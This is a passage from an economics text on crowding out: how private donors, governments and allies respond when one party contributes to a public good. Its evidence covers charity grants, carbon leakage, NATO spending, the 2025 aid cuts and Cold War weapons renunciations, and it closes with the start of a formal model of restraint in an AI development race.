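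The experiments left out some mechanisms that could matter outside the laboratory. Participants in Andreoni's and the Nottingham games knew exactly what the fund was worth to them, so a leader could not teach them that a danger was serious. A follower who kept his tokens gained only what he kept, whereas in a race he could also take customers from the person who gave or get ahead of him. No experiment described here included that incentive.

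Laboratory experiments can also exaggerate crowding out. Andreoni found a rate of about 0.7, while estimates for actual charities at the time ranged from 0.05 to 0.28. He suggested that his design had removed many influences on donors outside the laboratory, such as sympathy for a cause, pressure from friends and political commitment. People who give for such reasons may ignore government contributions.

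## Government grants and private donations

Economists have studied government grants to charities more than any other case of crowding out. Their estimates range from donations falling by more than the amount of the grant to donations rising slightly, largely because it is hard to know what donors would have given without the grant.

### Why grants and gifts rise together

Suppose a storm wrecks several ships near the lighthouse, and without a grant the owners would raise their gifts to the fund by $15. If the government gives the fund $20 and the owners raise their gifts by only $5, the grant has displaced $10, a crowding-out rate of 0.5. An economist who saw only the accounts would calculate a rate of −0.25 and conclude that the grant had attracted gifts.

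Grants and gifts can also move together for reasons other than need. Payne (1998) noted that the voters who elect the officials who approve grants are also the people who donate, so a popular cause gets more of both. A charity with a good reputation also attracts both, and some governments match private gifts, in which case the gifts cause the grants. All of these bias estimates towards crowding in. Early studies also relied on tax returns or general surveys, so they could not match a person's gifts to public spending on the same purpose. According to Ribar and Wilhelm, this mismatch biases estimates towards zero.

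One remedy is to follow the same charities for several years in a panel and compare each charity with itself over time. This removes the effect of anything permanent, such as a good reputation, but not the effect of a storm that strikes in one year.

Another remedy is to use an instrument, which is something that changes grants and affects donors only through the grants. If the port's representative joins the budget committee and wins the fund $20 in a calm year, and the owners then give $10 less, the grant is the likely reason. Payne used the total that government paid to individuals in each state as an instrument for grants to charities there. An extra dollar of government money seemed to have no effect on gifts until she used the instrument, which showed a drop of about 50 cents. But good instruments are rare. Ribar and Wilhelm object to this one because payments to individuals may reduce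 need, and so reduce gifts directly.

In *Does the NEA Crowd Out Private Charitable Contributions to the Arts?*, Dokko (2007) used a sudden, major cut to the National Endowment for the Arts, the US government's arts agency, to measure crowding out. She estimated that private gifts to arts organisations rose by 60 cents to a dollar for each dollar cut.

### Averages across studies

About two thirds of published estimates of the relationship between government support and private donations are negative, but their average depends heavily on the method. The meta-analysis *Government support and charitable donations* finds that an extra dollar of government support is associated, on average, with a fall of 64 cents in private donations in experiments (95 per cent confidence interval 58 to 70 cents) and a rise of 6 cents in other data.

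Lu (2016), in *The Philanthropic Consequence of Government Grants to Nonprofit Organizations*, pooled 637 estimates from 60 studies and found a correlation of roughly 0.01 to 0.06 between government grants and private donations. At 0.06, differences in grants account for less than 0.5% of the variation in donations. Lu concludes that grants have almost no effect on donations in either direction and that charities should worry less about a trade-off between the two.

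These averages are weaker evidence than the number of studies suggests, because they combine raw correlations with corrected estimates. In *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, Andreoni and Payne (2011) estimated that an extra dollar in grants raised gifts by 2.5 cents without an instrument, but lowered them by about 76 cents with one, using the same charities and years. Lu also found that results vary with whether a study makes such a correction, the kind of charity, and whether the data follow charities over time.

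In the updated review in IZA World of Labor, which relies less on averages, Bredtmann and Martínez Flores conclude that crowding out exists outside the laboratory but is usually small, and that some studies find crowding in. They advise governments not to fear that spending will drive out most private giving, and not to expect donors to replace what governments cut.

### Radio stations, relief agencies and churches

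Public radio lets researchers match private gifts to government grants, because listeners and the government fund the same stations. Kingma (1989), in *An Accurate Measurement of the Crowd-Out Effect, Income Effect, and Price Effect*, matched households' gifts to the accounts of their local stations and estimated a crowding-out rate of roughly 0.13. This estimate became a benchmark, but it may not be reliable. Manzoor and Straub (2005), in *The robustness of Kingma's crowd-out estimate*, reproduced it with his data, but it did not hold up when they applied his method to very similar data from 1996.

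Ribar and Wilhelm tested their theory of large groups on 125 American charities that work in international relief and development. They chose this field because American donors are unlikely to benefit from the work. The average charity received $13.2 million a year in private gifts and $9.7 million from governments. Ribar and Wilhelm compared the charities from 1987 to 1992, adding controls at each step.

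| What the comparison controls for | Fall in gifts per extra dollar of government money |
|---|---|
| The year | 2.2 cents |
| Also the charity | 6.4 cents |
| Also changes in each field of work from year to year | 8.8 cents |
| Also changes in each region from year to year | 9.3 cents |
| Also changes of chief executive | 12.9 cents |

Only the last estimate is clearly different from zero, and its confidence interval extends to about 23 cents. The estimates grow with each set of controls, as expected if need and reputation had been masking some crowding out. Some influences remain uncontrolled, and Ribar and Wilhelm found no instrument they trusted, so the true figure could be higher still. When they used the previous year's government money instead, the effect disappeared. A rate near 1 would require the remaining influences to be very strong.

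They also measured how donors to one charity respond when similar charities spend more. This is closer to a unilateral contribution than a grant is, because donors to the first charity pay nothing for the extra work. Their gifts fell by about 5 cents, and at most 8 cents, for each dollar the other charities spent.

The 1930s look like a clearer case of displacement. Roberts pointed out that private charity for the American poor shrank as public relief grew. Gruber and Hungerman (2007), in *Faith-Based Charity and Crowd-Out During the Great Depression*, studied six large Christian denominations. They used the political strength of each state's members of Congress as an instrument for local spending under the New Deal, the Roosevelt government's relief and recovery programmes. They estimated that the New Deal reduced the churches' charitable spending by 30 per cent, but that this was only about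 3 cents per dollar of government spending.

Both figures can be right because New Deal spending was about ten times as large as the churches' charitable spending. Even if the churches had stopped giving altogether, the crowding-out rate would have been only about 0.1. A low rate can therefore mean either that contributors hardly reacted or that they withdrew much of their giving but had little to withdraw. The share of their own contributions that they withdrew distinguishes the two cases.

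### Charities that ask for less

Andreoni and Payne found a much higher rate of crowding out than most researchers, and they attribute it to the behaviour of charities. They used the tax returns of 8,062 American charities from 1985 to 2002, in fields such as housing, food and legal aid. Their instrument for grants was the seniority of each state's members of the House of Representatives, which affects how much federal money reaches the state. Their instruments for fundraising were the charity's debts and its spending on rent and heating. They reasoned that a charity with rising costs asks for more money, while its donors know little about its bills.

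They estimated three quantities.

1. An extra $1,000 in grants lowers private gifts by about $757.
2. The same $1,000 lowers the charity's spending on fundraising by about $141.
3. Each dollar spent on fundraising brings in about $5.64 in gifts.

Cutting fundraising by $141 therefore reduces gifts by about $800, slightly more than the total fall of $757. This implies that donors themselves gave about $40 more in response to the grant. After the fall in gifts and the saving on fundraising, the grant still leaves the charity with $384 more to spend on its work.

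Suppose the secretary of the lighthouse fund writes to shipowners every spring to ask for donations. When the fund receives a grant, he writes fewer letters, and some owners who would have given do not. Donations fall even though no owner has decided that the light is now bright enough. In the neutrality theorem, by contrast, the owners themselves decide to give less.

The government can do little if donors deliberately offset a grant, but if charities respond to the grant by fundraising less, it can make grants conditional on keeping up fundraising or raising a matching sum. A fall in donations caused by reduced fundraising also doesn't show whether donors care only about the total provided.

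Charities have reasons to forgo fundraising that brings in more than five dollars per dollar spent. Managers cannot keep any surplus for themselves, and many regard fundraising as a necessary evil. Donors and rating agencies also dislike charities that spend heavily on it. Industry guides suggest that established campaigns should bring in between $3 and $10 per dollar, so a return of $5.64 is normal for the sector.

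The estimate of 76 cents is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 18 cents to more than a dollar. The instruments for grants are only moderately strong, and they work in an unexpected direction, since states with more senior Democratic representatives received smaller grants. Andreoni and Payne suggest that senior members may direct money to individuals instead, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

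How much of the crowding out comes from donors and how much from reduced fundraising also depends on the return to fundraising. If the return were $3, at the bottom of the industry's range, the cut in fundraising would explain only $423 of the $757, and donors' withdrawals would explain the other $334. When Andreoni and Payne added or dropped groups of charities, total crowding out ranged from 55 to 126 per cent of the grant. Reduced fundraising accounted for at least 72 per cent of it each time, and the donors' response ranged from giving 18 cents more per dollar of grant to giving 36 cents less. The sample left out charities that never reported fundraising costs, which have no such spending to cut.

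Some of the donations that one charity loses may go to another, because fundraising partly moves gifts between charities. The crowding-out rate for a single charity can therefore overstate the loss to charities as a whole.

Evidence from other countries is mixed. In *Crowding Oot*, a study of more than 13,000 Canadian charities, Andreoni and Payne (2013) again found that individuals would give more after a grant if fundraising stayed the same. Their work implies that charities respond to a cut in grants by asking for more. De Wit and colleagues report that Schubert and Boenigk found the opposite in Germany, where charities that lost government money had increasing difficulty raising income from other sources, probably because they could no longer afford to fundraise.

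### What donors know, and what a grant tells them

Donors can't offset a grant that they have not heard of. *Heterogeneity in crowding-out* (de Wit, Bekkers and Broese van Groenou, 2017) compares Dutch survey answers about giving with press coverage and charities' accounts from 2002 to 2014. The coverage often did not match what had happened to government support. Government money displaced some gifts to social services, health and nature, but not to international development. Even in those three fields, donors did not fully make up for cuts. Summarizing his findings, de Wit (2019) adds that only highly educated people were likely to give less when the press published more about public funding.

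Ribar and Wilhelm doubted that donors respond weakly to government grants because they don't know about them. They imagined a donor with an income of $50,000 who gives $1,000, cares only about the total and expects the government to give $100. He would ignore the grant only if he were extremely unsure of its size, with a standard deviation of about $370. A donor that unsure would pay up to $71 to learn the size, and he could find out by asking the charity. This is a good argument that such a donor would not stay ignorant, but real donors may still be uninformed, because someone who gives mainly for the satisfaction of giving has little reason to ask.

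Two lottery studies described by IZA World of Labor fit the idea that awareness matters. Some American states spend lottery revenue on schools. Between 1989 and 2009, this revenue reduced people's gifts to education by 8 per cent, partly because some states advertised what the lottery paid for. In the United Kingdom, researchers studied about 5,000 charities that had applied for National Lottery grants between 2002 and 2005, comparing winners with unsuccessful applicants, whose incomes had been following similar trends. The grants did not displace the winners' other income, and medium-sized charities received more of it. These grants came from ticket sales, so donors could not count them as tax they had already paid.

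A grant may also attract donations by signalling that a charity is sound, since an agency that has checked the charity's accounts and work knows more about it than most donors do. In *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants*, Heutel (2014) tested this idea with the tax returns of American charities. He found that donations rose with grants, and de Wit and colleagues note that the relationship was stronger among younger charities. The signalling explanation predicts this, because the public knows less about younger charities. However, a fast-growing young charity may win both grants and donations for another reason, such as an able founder, so the stronger relationship does not prove that grants act as signals.

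The source of the money can also matter. De Wit and colleagues cite an experiment in which business funding reduced gifts from individuals, and suggest that donors may see such funding as a sign of unwanted corporate influence. A grant that reduces individual gifts when it comes from a company could therefore increase them if it came from a foundation.

### A direct test with public radio

Most researchers test neutrality through grants, but Warr's theorem is about the distribution of income. Brunner (1997), in *An Empirical Test of Neutrality and the Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, tested the theorem with gifts to public radio in 183 American localities. Listeners don't use up the signal, and a station serves only its own area, so each locality has its own public good and distribution of income.

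Most listeners give nothing, so the limit on neutrality that Bergstrom, Blume and Varian found applies, and gifts should be larger where incomes are less equal. If neutrality held for the whole population, gifts would not depend on how equally a locality's income was divided. Brunner compared 1986 gifts with incomes in the 1990 census, controlling for average income, population, age, education, tax rates and government support.

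Gifts rose with inequality. His main estimate implies that a locality with inequality one standard deviation above the average raised about 20 per cent more. He repeated the test with six measures of inequality that emphasise different parts of the income range, and rejected neutrality with five of them.

The exception was the measure most sensitive to differences among the very rich. Brunner takes this as support for Warr, since public radio donors are mostly well off and a transfer among the rich is likely to be a transfer among contributors. This part of the argument is weak because he still estimates that a locality one standard deviation more unequal on that measure raised about 10 per cent more. The data just can't distinguish this from no effect.

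The comparison also covers a single point in time, and unequal cities may differ from more equal ones in ways he did not measure. For example, a city with a large hospital and a famous orchestra may have both unequal incomes and many keen listeners.

Brunner also estimated that a dollar of government support reduced gifts by only 7.5 cents, though he warned that this estimate would be too low if some state grants matched private gifts. He suggested that the rate is low because most of the taxpayers who fund the grants don't give to the station, so they have no gifts to cut. This can't be the whole explanation, because the offset formula implies that hundreds of listeners who cared only about the station's total funding would cut their gifts by nearly a dollar for every dollar of support, even if other people paid for all of that support. Some listeners must also enjoy giving or not know about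 the grants.

### Donors who move to other causes

People may also respond to public spending by giving to other causes. De Wit, Neumayr and colleagues (2018), in *Do Government Expenditures Shift Private Philanthropic Donations to Particular Fields of Welfare?*, compared the giving of 126,923 people in 19 countries. Where governments spent more on health and social protection, more people gave to the environment, international aid and the arts. They call this crosswise crowding-in. The amount people gave, however, was unrelated to government spending, overall or in any field.

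Donors may have a fairly fixed budget for giving, according to *Does Public Funding Discourage or Shift Private Philanthropic Donation?*, a March 2026 research note on the same study. If so, they would have little extra to give when a government cuts its spending.

The crowding-out rate can depend on whether one counts gifts to a single charity or to all charities. Suppose a household gives $100 a year to a clinic. The state then spends $100 more on the clinic, and the household gives its $100 to a museum instead. The rate is 1 for the clinic and 0 for charity as a whole. A study of clinics and a study of total giving would produce different estimates, even though both measured correctly.

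The comparison between countries cannot show that public spending caused the shift. Countries with large welfare states differ from others in wealth, religion and history, and any of these might affect which causes people support. The extra donors to the arts and the environment also seem to have given little, since the amounts donated didn't rise with the number of donors.

People give time as well as money, so studies that count only one may miss part of the response to government spending. A study of 24 rich countries between 1981 and 2000, described in IZA World of Labor, found that people became less likely to volunteer when their governments raised social spending. The study followed the same countries over time, so lasting differences in culture or religion cannot explain the result.

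### Many small donors and a few large parties

This evidence is hard to reconcile with the pure form of the theory, which implies that a large population of small donors would offset a grant almost fully. In studies that separate donors' own reactions from the effects of fundraising, or control closely for need, donors reduce their giving by between zero and about a third of the extra grant money. Where total gifts fall by much more, the charities seem to be responsible for most of the fall.

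The offset could be larger among a few governments or AI developers than among these donors. In the warm-glow model, the offset is stronger when there are fewer contributors. Large states and companies also employ people to follow what their rivals are doing, while most donors don't know what the government gives. If donors respond more when a state advertises its lottery, parties that watch one another closely may respond more still.

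The fundraising mechanism has no exact counterpart among states or companies, since nobody has to ask them to contribute. Campaigners who press them to do more might play a similar role. If one company's restraint led campaigners to press its rivals less, those rivals could do less even if they did not think the danger had fallen.

Researchers have also studied how governments react to private donations. De Wit and colleagues cite research on American higher education in which public subsidies fell when private gifts rose. Sav, who conducted one of these studies, argues that the gifts let politicians spend tax money on things that would win them more votes. Heutel's estimates for charities in general also suggest that government grants fall when private gifts rise, but are too imprecise to rule out no effect. A legislature that reviews a university's budget every year can see its private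 income and has other uses for public money.

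## How states respond when one acts alone

Researchers can study how governments respond to one another's emissions, military spending, foreign aid and weapons. In each area, an event that prompts one government to act, such as a war or a recession, may also prompt its neighbours to act.

### How an emissions cut leaks abroad

In Hoel's model, other countries abate less after a unilateral cut because the problem has become less pressing for them. Emissions abroad can rise even if other governments don't care about the climate. Leakage is the part of one country's cut that is offset by higher emissions elsewhere, and it happens mainly through fuel prices and the movement of production.

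Suppose the world burns 100 units of coal a year, half of it in a group of countries that then caps its use at 40 units. The price of coal falls, so mines produce less and buyers elsewhere burn more. If each 1 per cent fall in price leads mines to cut output by 1 per cent and buyers elsewhere to burn half a per cent more, the price settles 8 per cent lower. Mines then produce 92 units and the other countries burn 52 instead of 50. That increase offsets two of the ten units the group cut, a leakage rate of 20 per cent. If mines produced the same amount at any price, the other countries would burn all ten of those units.

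A carbon price also raises the cost of making steel or cement at home. Customers may switch to foreign suppliers, and companies may build their next plant abroad. A charge on imports can discourage this, but it doesn't stop the price of coal from falling.

### When trade leads others to cut as well

Copeland and Taylor (2003), in *Free Trade and Global Warming*, put free riding and leakage into one model and found that other countries might respond to one country's emissions cut by cutting their own. In the model, many countries produce a dirty good and a clean good. Each government decides how many emission permits to issue, weighing the income from one more permit against the harm from one more unit of emissions. Without trade, the model gives the same result as Hoel's.

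When countries trade, emission cuts by some of them make the dirty good scarcer and raise its world price. Copeland and Taylor divide another country's response into three effects.

- *Free riding.* The world is cleaner, so another unit of emissions does less harm, and the government issues more permits.
- *Substitution.* The dirty good sells for more, so a permit earns more, and the government issues more of them. This is leakage. A weaker effect works against it, because a clean environment has become cheaper relative to the dirty good and people want more of it.
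- *Income*, which they call bootstrapping. A country that exports the dirty good gets richer. Richer people want a cleaner environment, so the government issues fewer permits. A country that imports the dirty good gets poorer and issues more.

Suppose a country makes only the dirty good and exports 60 per cent of it. Other countries cut their emissions by 1 per cent, and the price of the dirty good rises by 0.5 per cent. The country's people buy the good too, so the real value of a permit and their real income both rise by only 0.3 per cent. Suppose also that the harm from another unit of emissions falls by 0.1 per cent because the world is cleaner.

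The government will issue fewer permits only if higher income raises the value people place on avoiding harm by more than 0.4 per cent, which is more than 1.33 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in income. If the country also made the clean good, it could move workers into dirty production, leakage would be stronger, and the income effect would have to be larger.

The outcome can therefore depend on who leads. If rich countries import dirty goods from poor ones, a cut by the rich countries raises incomes in the poor ones and may lead them to cut too. A cut by the poor countries makes the rich ones poorer, so they emit more. Countries that sell coal or oil lose money when others burn less, so the income effect should push them to emit more as well.

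Copeland and Taylor don't claim to know how strong these responses are. They note that under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, a country with 1 per cent more income per person tended to pledge a cut about 0.1 per cent greater. This suggests that richer countries want to do more, but it doesn't show how any country responds to another's cut.

### Estimates of leakage

Economists estimate leakage either by adding a carbon price to a model of the economy or by looking for changes after a real policy took effect. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews both kinds of study for schemes in which a government caps emissions and lets companies trade permits. *How the EU's carbon price on imports strengthens climate policies globally* (Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, 2026) describes a model of trade among 43 countries in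 which the European Union charges $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide.

Two OECD working papers use data on actual trade. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* compares the strictness of countries' climate policies with the emissions from producing their imports. *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk* covers cement and steel plants.

| Source | What it covers | Share of the cut undone abroad |
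|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 25 modelling studies of emissions trading | −8% to 90%, mean 27% |
| Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research | Model of an EU carbon price | 40%, or 15% with a charge on imports |
| *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* | 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries, 2000–2020 | Median 3%, mean 14% |
| *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk* | Cement and steel plants | About 13% |

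Estimates from trade data are lower partly because they leave out fuel prices. They are also averages over very different cases, with leakage much higher than the median in small open economies and in sectors such as basic metals.

Chen and colleagues pooled three studies of how emissions trading had affected trade in goods and found even less leakage, with an average effect too small to distinguish from zero. But most of this research covers years when the EU gave vulnerable industries many of their permits free, so those companies bore little of the cost. Research from those years can't show what would have happened if they had paid in full.

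The evidence on investment is stronger. Four studies, covering France, Germany, China and other places, together show that companies under emissions trading shifted investment to places without it. Companies in China's trial schemes did so even though permits cost only about $5 per tonne. A new factory takes years to build and then runs for decades, so trade figures from a scheme's early years would leave out much of this leakage.

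Leakage also depends on whether neighbouring areas can easily supply the same product. In the north-eastern United States, where a group of states capped emissions from power plants, the plants bought more electricity from gas-fired stations in neighbouring states. In Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama, by contrast, companies under the cap also cut emissions at sites the cap didn't cover. Chen and colleagues suggest that improvements in energy efficiency had spread within the companies.

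Leakage falls as more countries join a scheme, because fewer remain outside to increase their emissions. In the modelling studies, extending a scheme to cover another 10 per cent of the world's emissions lowers the leakage rate by about 4.7 percentage points. In one model that Chen and colleagues cite, leakage from Europe through lost competitiveness falls from 28 per cent to 3 per cent if China joins.

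If the average of the models is about right, leakage offsets roughly a quarter of a unilateral cut. This isn't the full crowding-out rate, because models of this kind usually hold other governments' policies fixed, as Copeland and Taylor point out. The models therefore leave out both free riding and governments that follow the leader's example.

### Whether carbon prices spread

Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *The International Diffusion of Policies for Climate Change Mitigation*, tested whether governments copy one another's carbon prices. For each year from 1988 to 2020, they estimated the chance that a country without a carbon price would adopt one. They controlled for the country's income, growth, emissions and trade, and included a measure of how many other countries already had a carbon price, giving more weight to large and nearby economies.

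A country was more likely to adopt a carbon price if such economies had one. By their estimate, Canada's adoption raised the chance that the United States would follow by about 11 per cent. The effect disappeared when they replaced the real distances between countries with random ones, so it is less likely to reflect only a worldwide trend.

They then simulated how far a carbon price would spread. For 76 per cent of the countries without one in 2020, adopting it would cut emissions more abroad than at home. In the terms used for the lighthouse fund, that is a crowding-out rate below −1. But most countries emit little, so a small influence on a large neighbour can outweigh their own cuts. The simulation also assumes that every carbon price lowers emissions by the same percentage, though some governments charge a few dollars per tonne and others over a hundred. The overall effect is modest,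 with copying adding about 11 percentage points to the share of countries with a carbon price by 2050.

The result also depends on whether carbon taxes and emissions trading count as the same policy. Dolphin and Pollitt treated them as separate policies and found no evidence that either had spread. When Linsenmeier and colleagues looked at only one type, they found effects of similar size, but these were no longer statistically significant.

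*Leadership in carbon pricing encourages other countries to follow* (2023), a brief for policymakers, concludes that governments can introduce carbon pricing without worrying about free riding. Its data can't support so strong a claim, because they record whether a country has a carbon price but not how high the price is or how much the country emits. A government that kept its carbon price low because its neighbours were doing more would still count as a follower. So would one that adopted a price and then relaxed its rules on cars and power stations.

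Governments also pass more climate laws of all kinds after other countries have done so. But the number of laws elsewhere and the evidence of warming both grow every year, so governments may be responding to the evidence instead.

The EU has given its trading partners a more direct reason to follow. Since early 2026, exporters of steel, cement and some other products to the EU have had to pay a charge for their emissions, unless their own country has a carbon price. A partner that introduces one can collect the money itself. *Carbon pricing beyond borders* (2026), a working paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, compares 163 countries from 2014 to 2025. After the European Commission previewed the charge in 2019, countries that depended more on the affected exports announced more carbon prices. Each extra percentage point of exposure raised the probability of an announcement by about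 2 per cent, mostly in high and upper middle-income countries.

In the Potsdam Institute's model, an EU carbon price alone would cut European emissions by 505 million tonnes a year, but world emissions by only 305 million. Adding the charge on imports would increase the world reduction to 399 million tonnes. Canada, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would then find it cheaper to adopt carbon prices of their own, bringing the total to 691 million. China would join only if the price were below $20 per tonne, so a higher price does not always lead more states to join.

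These countries are responding to a charge, so their actions don't show that they would follow the EU's example without one. The charge makes it more expensive for them to do nothing, much as a shipowner lowers what another would pay for a gift by offering to cover part of it.

### Whether allies rely on one another's armies

In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser treated deterrence as a public good for an alliance's members. Their model works like the lighthouse fund with owners of unequal wealth. Suppose A has $150, B has $90, and both value the light and private spending equally. The fund then holds $80 and each owner keeps $80. A gives $70 (47 per cent of his income) and B gives $10 (11 per cent). Olson and Zeckhauser found this pattern in NATO in 1964, when members with larger economies tended to spend a larger share of their income on defence.

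In *Free-Riding in Alliances*, Plümper and Neumayer object that this pattern doesn't establish free riding, because large countries have wider military interests and would spend more anyway. The United States, for example, would have kept a fleet in the Pacific whatever Belgium spent on its army. They therefore look at how fast each country's spending grows, which removes lasting differences between countries in the level of spending.

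Growth rates in allies' military spending are also hard to interpret, because allies face the same opponent. When the Soviet Union built up its forces, both the United States and West Germany had a reason to spend more. Their budgets could rise together even if West Germany was spending less than it would have without American protection. The storm that raises both government grants and private gifts creates the same problem.

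Later tests have produced conflicting results. Many measure whether a country spends less when its allies spend more, giving extra weight to allies that are neighbours or trading partners. By this measure, NATO members seem to have relied on one another's spending between 1991 and 2020. Pedersen, Ohrt and Svendsen (2023) found that small members were free riding between 2009 and 2019, but less than expected, because contributing also brought them benefits of their own. But a study of 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007, summarized in PoliSciData's *Free-Riding in Alliances?*, found little evidence of free riding.

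According to E-International Relations' *What Do We Know about Alliances and Military Spending?*, there is little consensus among researchers on whether alliances affect military spending overall. Some find that countries free ride more when their ally is a democracy, perhaps because they trust it more to keep its promises. If so, countries offset more of a reliable ally's contribution than an unreliable one's, as Varian's model would suggest.

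NATO's total spending may also be the wrong measure. The Atlantic Council notes that it is hardly a public good, because each member decides whether to send its forces. The treaty obliges a member to take only the action "it deems necessary" when another is attacked, so Spanish soldiers protect Estonia less surely than they protect Spain. If allies' armies are poor substitutes for a country's own, that country has less reason to cut its budget when an ally spends more.

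Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 was closer to an experiment, because it alarmed every NATO member but especially those that border Russia or Ukraine. In *Contributing to the global public good*, Krüger and Neugart (2026) compared each country with an artificial one made by combining others. The members on the border raised their military spending by more than their artificial counterparts did, and the other members didn't cut theirs.

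This is the best evidence here against a large offset, since extra spending in Poland or the Baltic states also protects Germany and France. But the annexation of Crimea worried Germany and France too, and at a summit that September all NATO members agreed to aim for 2 per cent of GDP. The data show no visible cut in the other members' budgets, but those members might have raised them further without the extra spending by the border states.

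The same difficulty arises for the years since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In 2025 NATO raised its target to 5 per cent of GDP by 2035. *Defence Spending* (2026), published in July by the Estonian research centre ICDS, reports that members increased their budgets again. They might have done so because Russia had become more dangerous, because they had agreed to a common target, or because they had come to doubt that the United States would defend them. The last reason would be evidence of earlier free riding, because a country that had been relying on an ally would spend more once it doubted that ally.

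Military aid to Ukraine is a slightly clearer case. The American government almost stopped approving new aid in 2025, while the war went on much as before, and European governments gave more. They thought a Ukrainian defeat would endanger them and could see what aid was missing. The theory predicts that states will replace lost contributions under these conditions.

### The American aid cuts of 2025

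In January 2025 the American government froze most foreign aid, and by July it had closed USAID, its main aid agency. The United States had been the largest donor. In 2024 it gave about $63 billion of the $212 billion in aid that the OECD counted from its main group of donor countries.

The offset formula implies that if donors cared only about the total aid that poor countries received, the others would have replaced nearly all of the American money, since each would spend only a few cents of an extra dollar on aid.

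Instead, several of the largest donors cut their own budgets. In June 2025 the OECD projected that total aid would fall by between 9 and 17 per cent that year, after a 9 per cent fall in 2024. It based this on cuts announced by France, Germany and the United Kingdom as well as the United States. In February the British government had said it would lower aid from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income by 2027.

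Some donors planned to cut aid before the American cuts, so Sugden's theory of reciprocity, in which they would be following the American example, doesn't fit every country. The Dutch coalition agreed on large cuts in 2024, and the French government proposed its own in October of that year, before Donald Trump won the American election. Budgets were tight across Europe, and governments were spending less of their aid money on refugees at home.

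The British cut was less directly connected to American policy. The government said it needed the money for defence, on which the United States was pressing its allies to spend more. When one country threatens to withdraw from two public goods at once, its partners may replace its contribution to the one that protects them and fund this by giving less to the other.

We can't observe what these governments would have given if the United States had kept paying. But they could have fully offset the American cuts only if they had been planning reductions tens of billions of dollars larger than the ones they made, which is implausible. It is much less clear whether they offset a small part of the cuts or imitated the United States.

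In some narrower cases, others have replaced part of the money that one state withdrew. In 2017, when the Trump administration barred American money from foreign organizations that provided or promoted abortion, the Dutch government started a fund called She Decides. Donors soon pledged about €180 million. Supporters expected American funding to fall by about $600 million over four years, so the pledges covered perhaps a third of the gap. In 2025, after the United States announced it would leave the World Health Organization, the other members raised their compulsory fees by 20 per cent, but the organization still had to plan for a budget about a fifth smaller than it had proposed.

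Earlier research also found little sign that donors give less when others give more. Ronald Davies and Stephan Klasen studied bilateral aid from 1988 to 2007 and found that a donor gave slightly more to a country when other donors did. Governments may use aid to win influence or contracts, which they would not gain from another donor's aid.

### Two American decisions to give up weapons

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence, whether or not the Soviet Union did the same. The United States then destroyed its stocks. The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, in 1972, but then secretly expanded its own programme. Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes and factories that the government set up in the early 1970s, eventually employed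 tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its land-based short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He also took bombers off alert. Eight days later Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps for the Soviet Union, and Boris Yeltsin added to them the following January. The two sides withdrew thousands of warheads without negotiating a treaty.

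One difference is how easily each side could see what the other was doing. A plant that grows anthrax looks much like one that makes vaccines, and the convention did not provide for inspections. The Soviet government could therefore expand its programme without losing the benefit of American restraint. In 1991 the Americans could not count Soviet warheads either, but satellites could show whether bombers were on alert and whether missile units had left their bases.

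The Soviet government may also have doubted that the United States had stopped. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, reported that the FBI had used double agents to persuade Moscow that a secret American programme was continuing. A state may not follow even a clear example of restraint if its intelligence service reports that the restraint is a trick.

The cases differed in more than visibility. Nixon's advisers thought that biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, so the United States gave up little by renouncing them. Soviet scientists, meanwhile, were persuading their leaders that genetic engineering would make these weapons far more powerful. American restraint did not make the weapons less attractive to the Soviet Union, and it gave the Soviets a chance to get ahead. The Soviet programme was also decades old by 1969 and might have grown as much if the American one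 had continued, so we can't call its growth an offset.

By contrast, Gorbachev had reasons of his own to withdraw nuclear weapons in 1991. Hardliners had tried to overthrow him that August, and the Soviet republics were breaking away with nuclear warheads on their territory. Both governments feared a loss of control over these weapons. Bush's announcement made withdrawal easier for Gorbachev, because he could present it as half of an exchange. Bush had also named the steps he wanted the Soviet Union to take, whereas Nixon had asked for nothing specific.

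With only two cases that differ in so many ways, it is impossible to say how much each difference mattered. Observation mattered again after 1991, when the question was whether the promises had been kept. American officials later complained that Russia had not carried out all the withdrawals it had announced. Russian officials disagreed, and without inspections neither side could prove its case.

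## Formal models of restraint in an AI race

Formal models of an AI race differ from the lighthouse fund because a competitor that speeds up both adds to a danger that all the competitors share and improves its own chance of winning a prize that the others lose.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman began this line of work with *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which teams decide how much care to take while competing to finish first. In a report for the research organization RAND, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Abraham, Kavner and Moon explain that the chance of disaster in that model depends on the teams' research ability, hostility to one another and knowledge of one another. They object that the model leaves out the teams' reasons for investing. Newer models include those reasons, so they can show how rivals respond when one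 developer holds back.

### What a laboratory gains by going faster

In Gan's model, each of N laboratories chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. It keeps to that share throughout the takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A laboratory that spends more finishes sooner. Its payoff is a product of three terms:

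payoff = e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (B + Πp)

- e^(−H) is the probability that no catastrophe happens. H is the industry's cumulative hazard, the average of the figures for the individual laboratories.
- e^(−rT) is the discount for finishing only after T months, at a monthly rate r.
- B is what the laboratory keeps whether or not it wins, Π is the prize, and p is its chance of winning, which rises if it finishes before the others.

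Suppose a laboratory considers finishing one month later. Let V be the amount by which the industry's cumulative hazard would fall if every laboratory took an extra month.

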